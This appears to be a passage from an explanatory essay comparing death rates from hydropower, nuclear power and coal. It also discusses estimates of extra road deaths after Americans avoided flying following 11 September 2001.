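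Dams sometimes fail catastrophically, yet few people who live below one seem to worry about it as much as people worry about reactors. Nearly all the deaths in the hydropower figure come from the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao Dam in China, which killed around 171,000 people, many of them through the hunger and disease that followed. Without Banqiao, the figure would be about 0.04. Banqiao was mainly a flood-control dam, so arguably not all its victims should count against electricity, but people living below a dam face the same danger from the water whatever the dam is for.

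Downer would reply that the nuclear record is too short to settle the death rate, just as it is too short to confirm the reliability that experts predict for reactors. A death rate for hydropower calculated in 1974, the year before the Banqiao dam failed, would have been far lower than one calculated afterwards, and a rare nuclear disaster could raise the nuclear figure in the same way.

Downer's argument leaves the ranking of nuclear power against wind and solar uncertain, but it doesn't come close to overturning the ranking against coal. Reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours in all, so one accident that killed 10,000 people would raise their rate from 0.03 to 0.13 deaths per terawatt-hour, three times the rate for wind. The toll of past accidents is also disputed. Our World in Data attributes fewer than 500 deaths to Chernobyl, while the World Health Organization has projected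 up to 9,000 eventual cancer deaths in the worst-affected countries, which would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.12. To match coal's rate, nuclear power would have to have killed about 2.5 million people.

Some people oppose nuclear power for reasons that don't depend on death rates. Fukushima forced about 80,000 people from their homes. Researchers whom Downer cites pointed out in the 1980s that people may also object to depending on experts or to giving large companies more power. Someone could know every number in the table and still consistently oppose reactors for those reasons. The table is a better argument against people who oppose reactors because they think coal is safer.

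### Driving instead of flying

Avoiding a safe technology can quickly cause deaths. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying for a time. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths after the attacks with the average for earlier years, and in 2004 he estimated that about 350 more people than usual had died on the roads in the last three months of 2001. In 2006 he extended the analysis to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked aircraft.

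Jenny Su and colleagues offered a different explanation for those deaths in 2009. They argued that total driving nationwide had not been unusually high, and that stress had made people drive worse. They found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, where citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also gone up. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with figures for each state. Road deaths had risen more in states where people drove more miles than before, and driving had increased most near New York and in states with many highways.

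The larger estimate seems too high for lost flights alone. Americans flew roughly 60 billion fewer miles within the country over that year. If they had driven all those miles alone, the average rate of about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles would have produced around 900 deaths. The true number must be lower, because most people share a car on long drives and some stayed at home. Fear was also not the only reason people flew less, since airport queues had grown and the economy was in recession.

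The comparison of risks for an individual traveller is much firmer than any of these totals. At about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a 1,000-mile drive led to a death about once in 67,000 journeys. In 2001 American airlines lost about one passenger in every 1.3 million boardings, even counting the hijackings and a separate crash in New York that November. Someone who drove 1,000 miles to avoid a flight therefore chose a journey about 20 times as dangerous.
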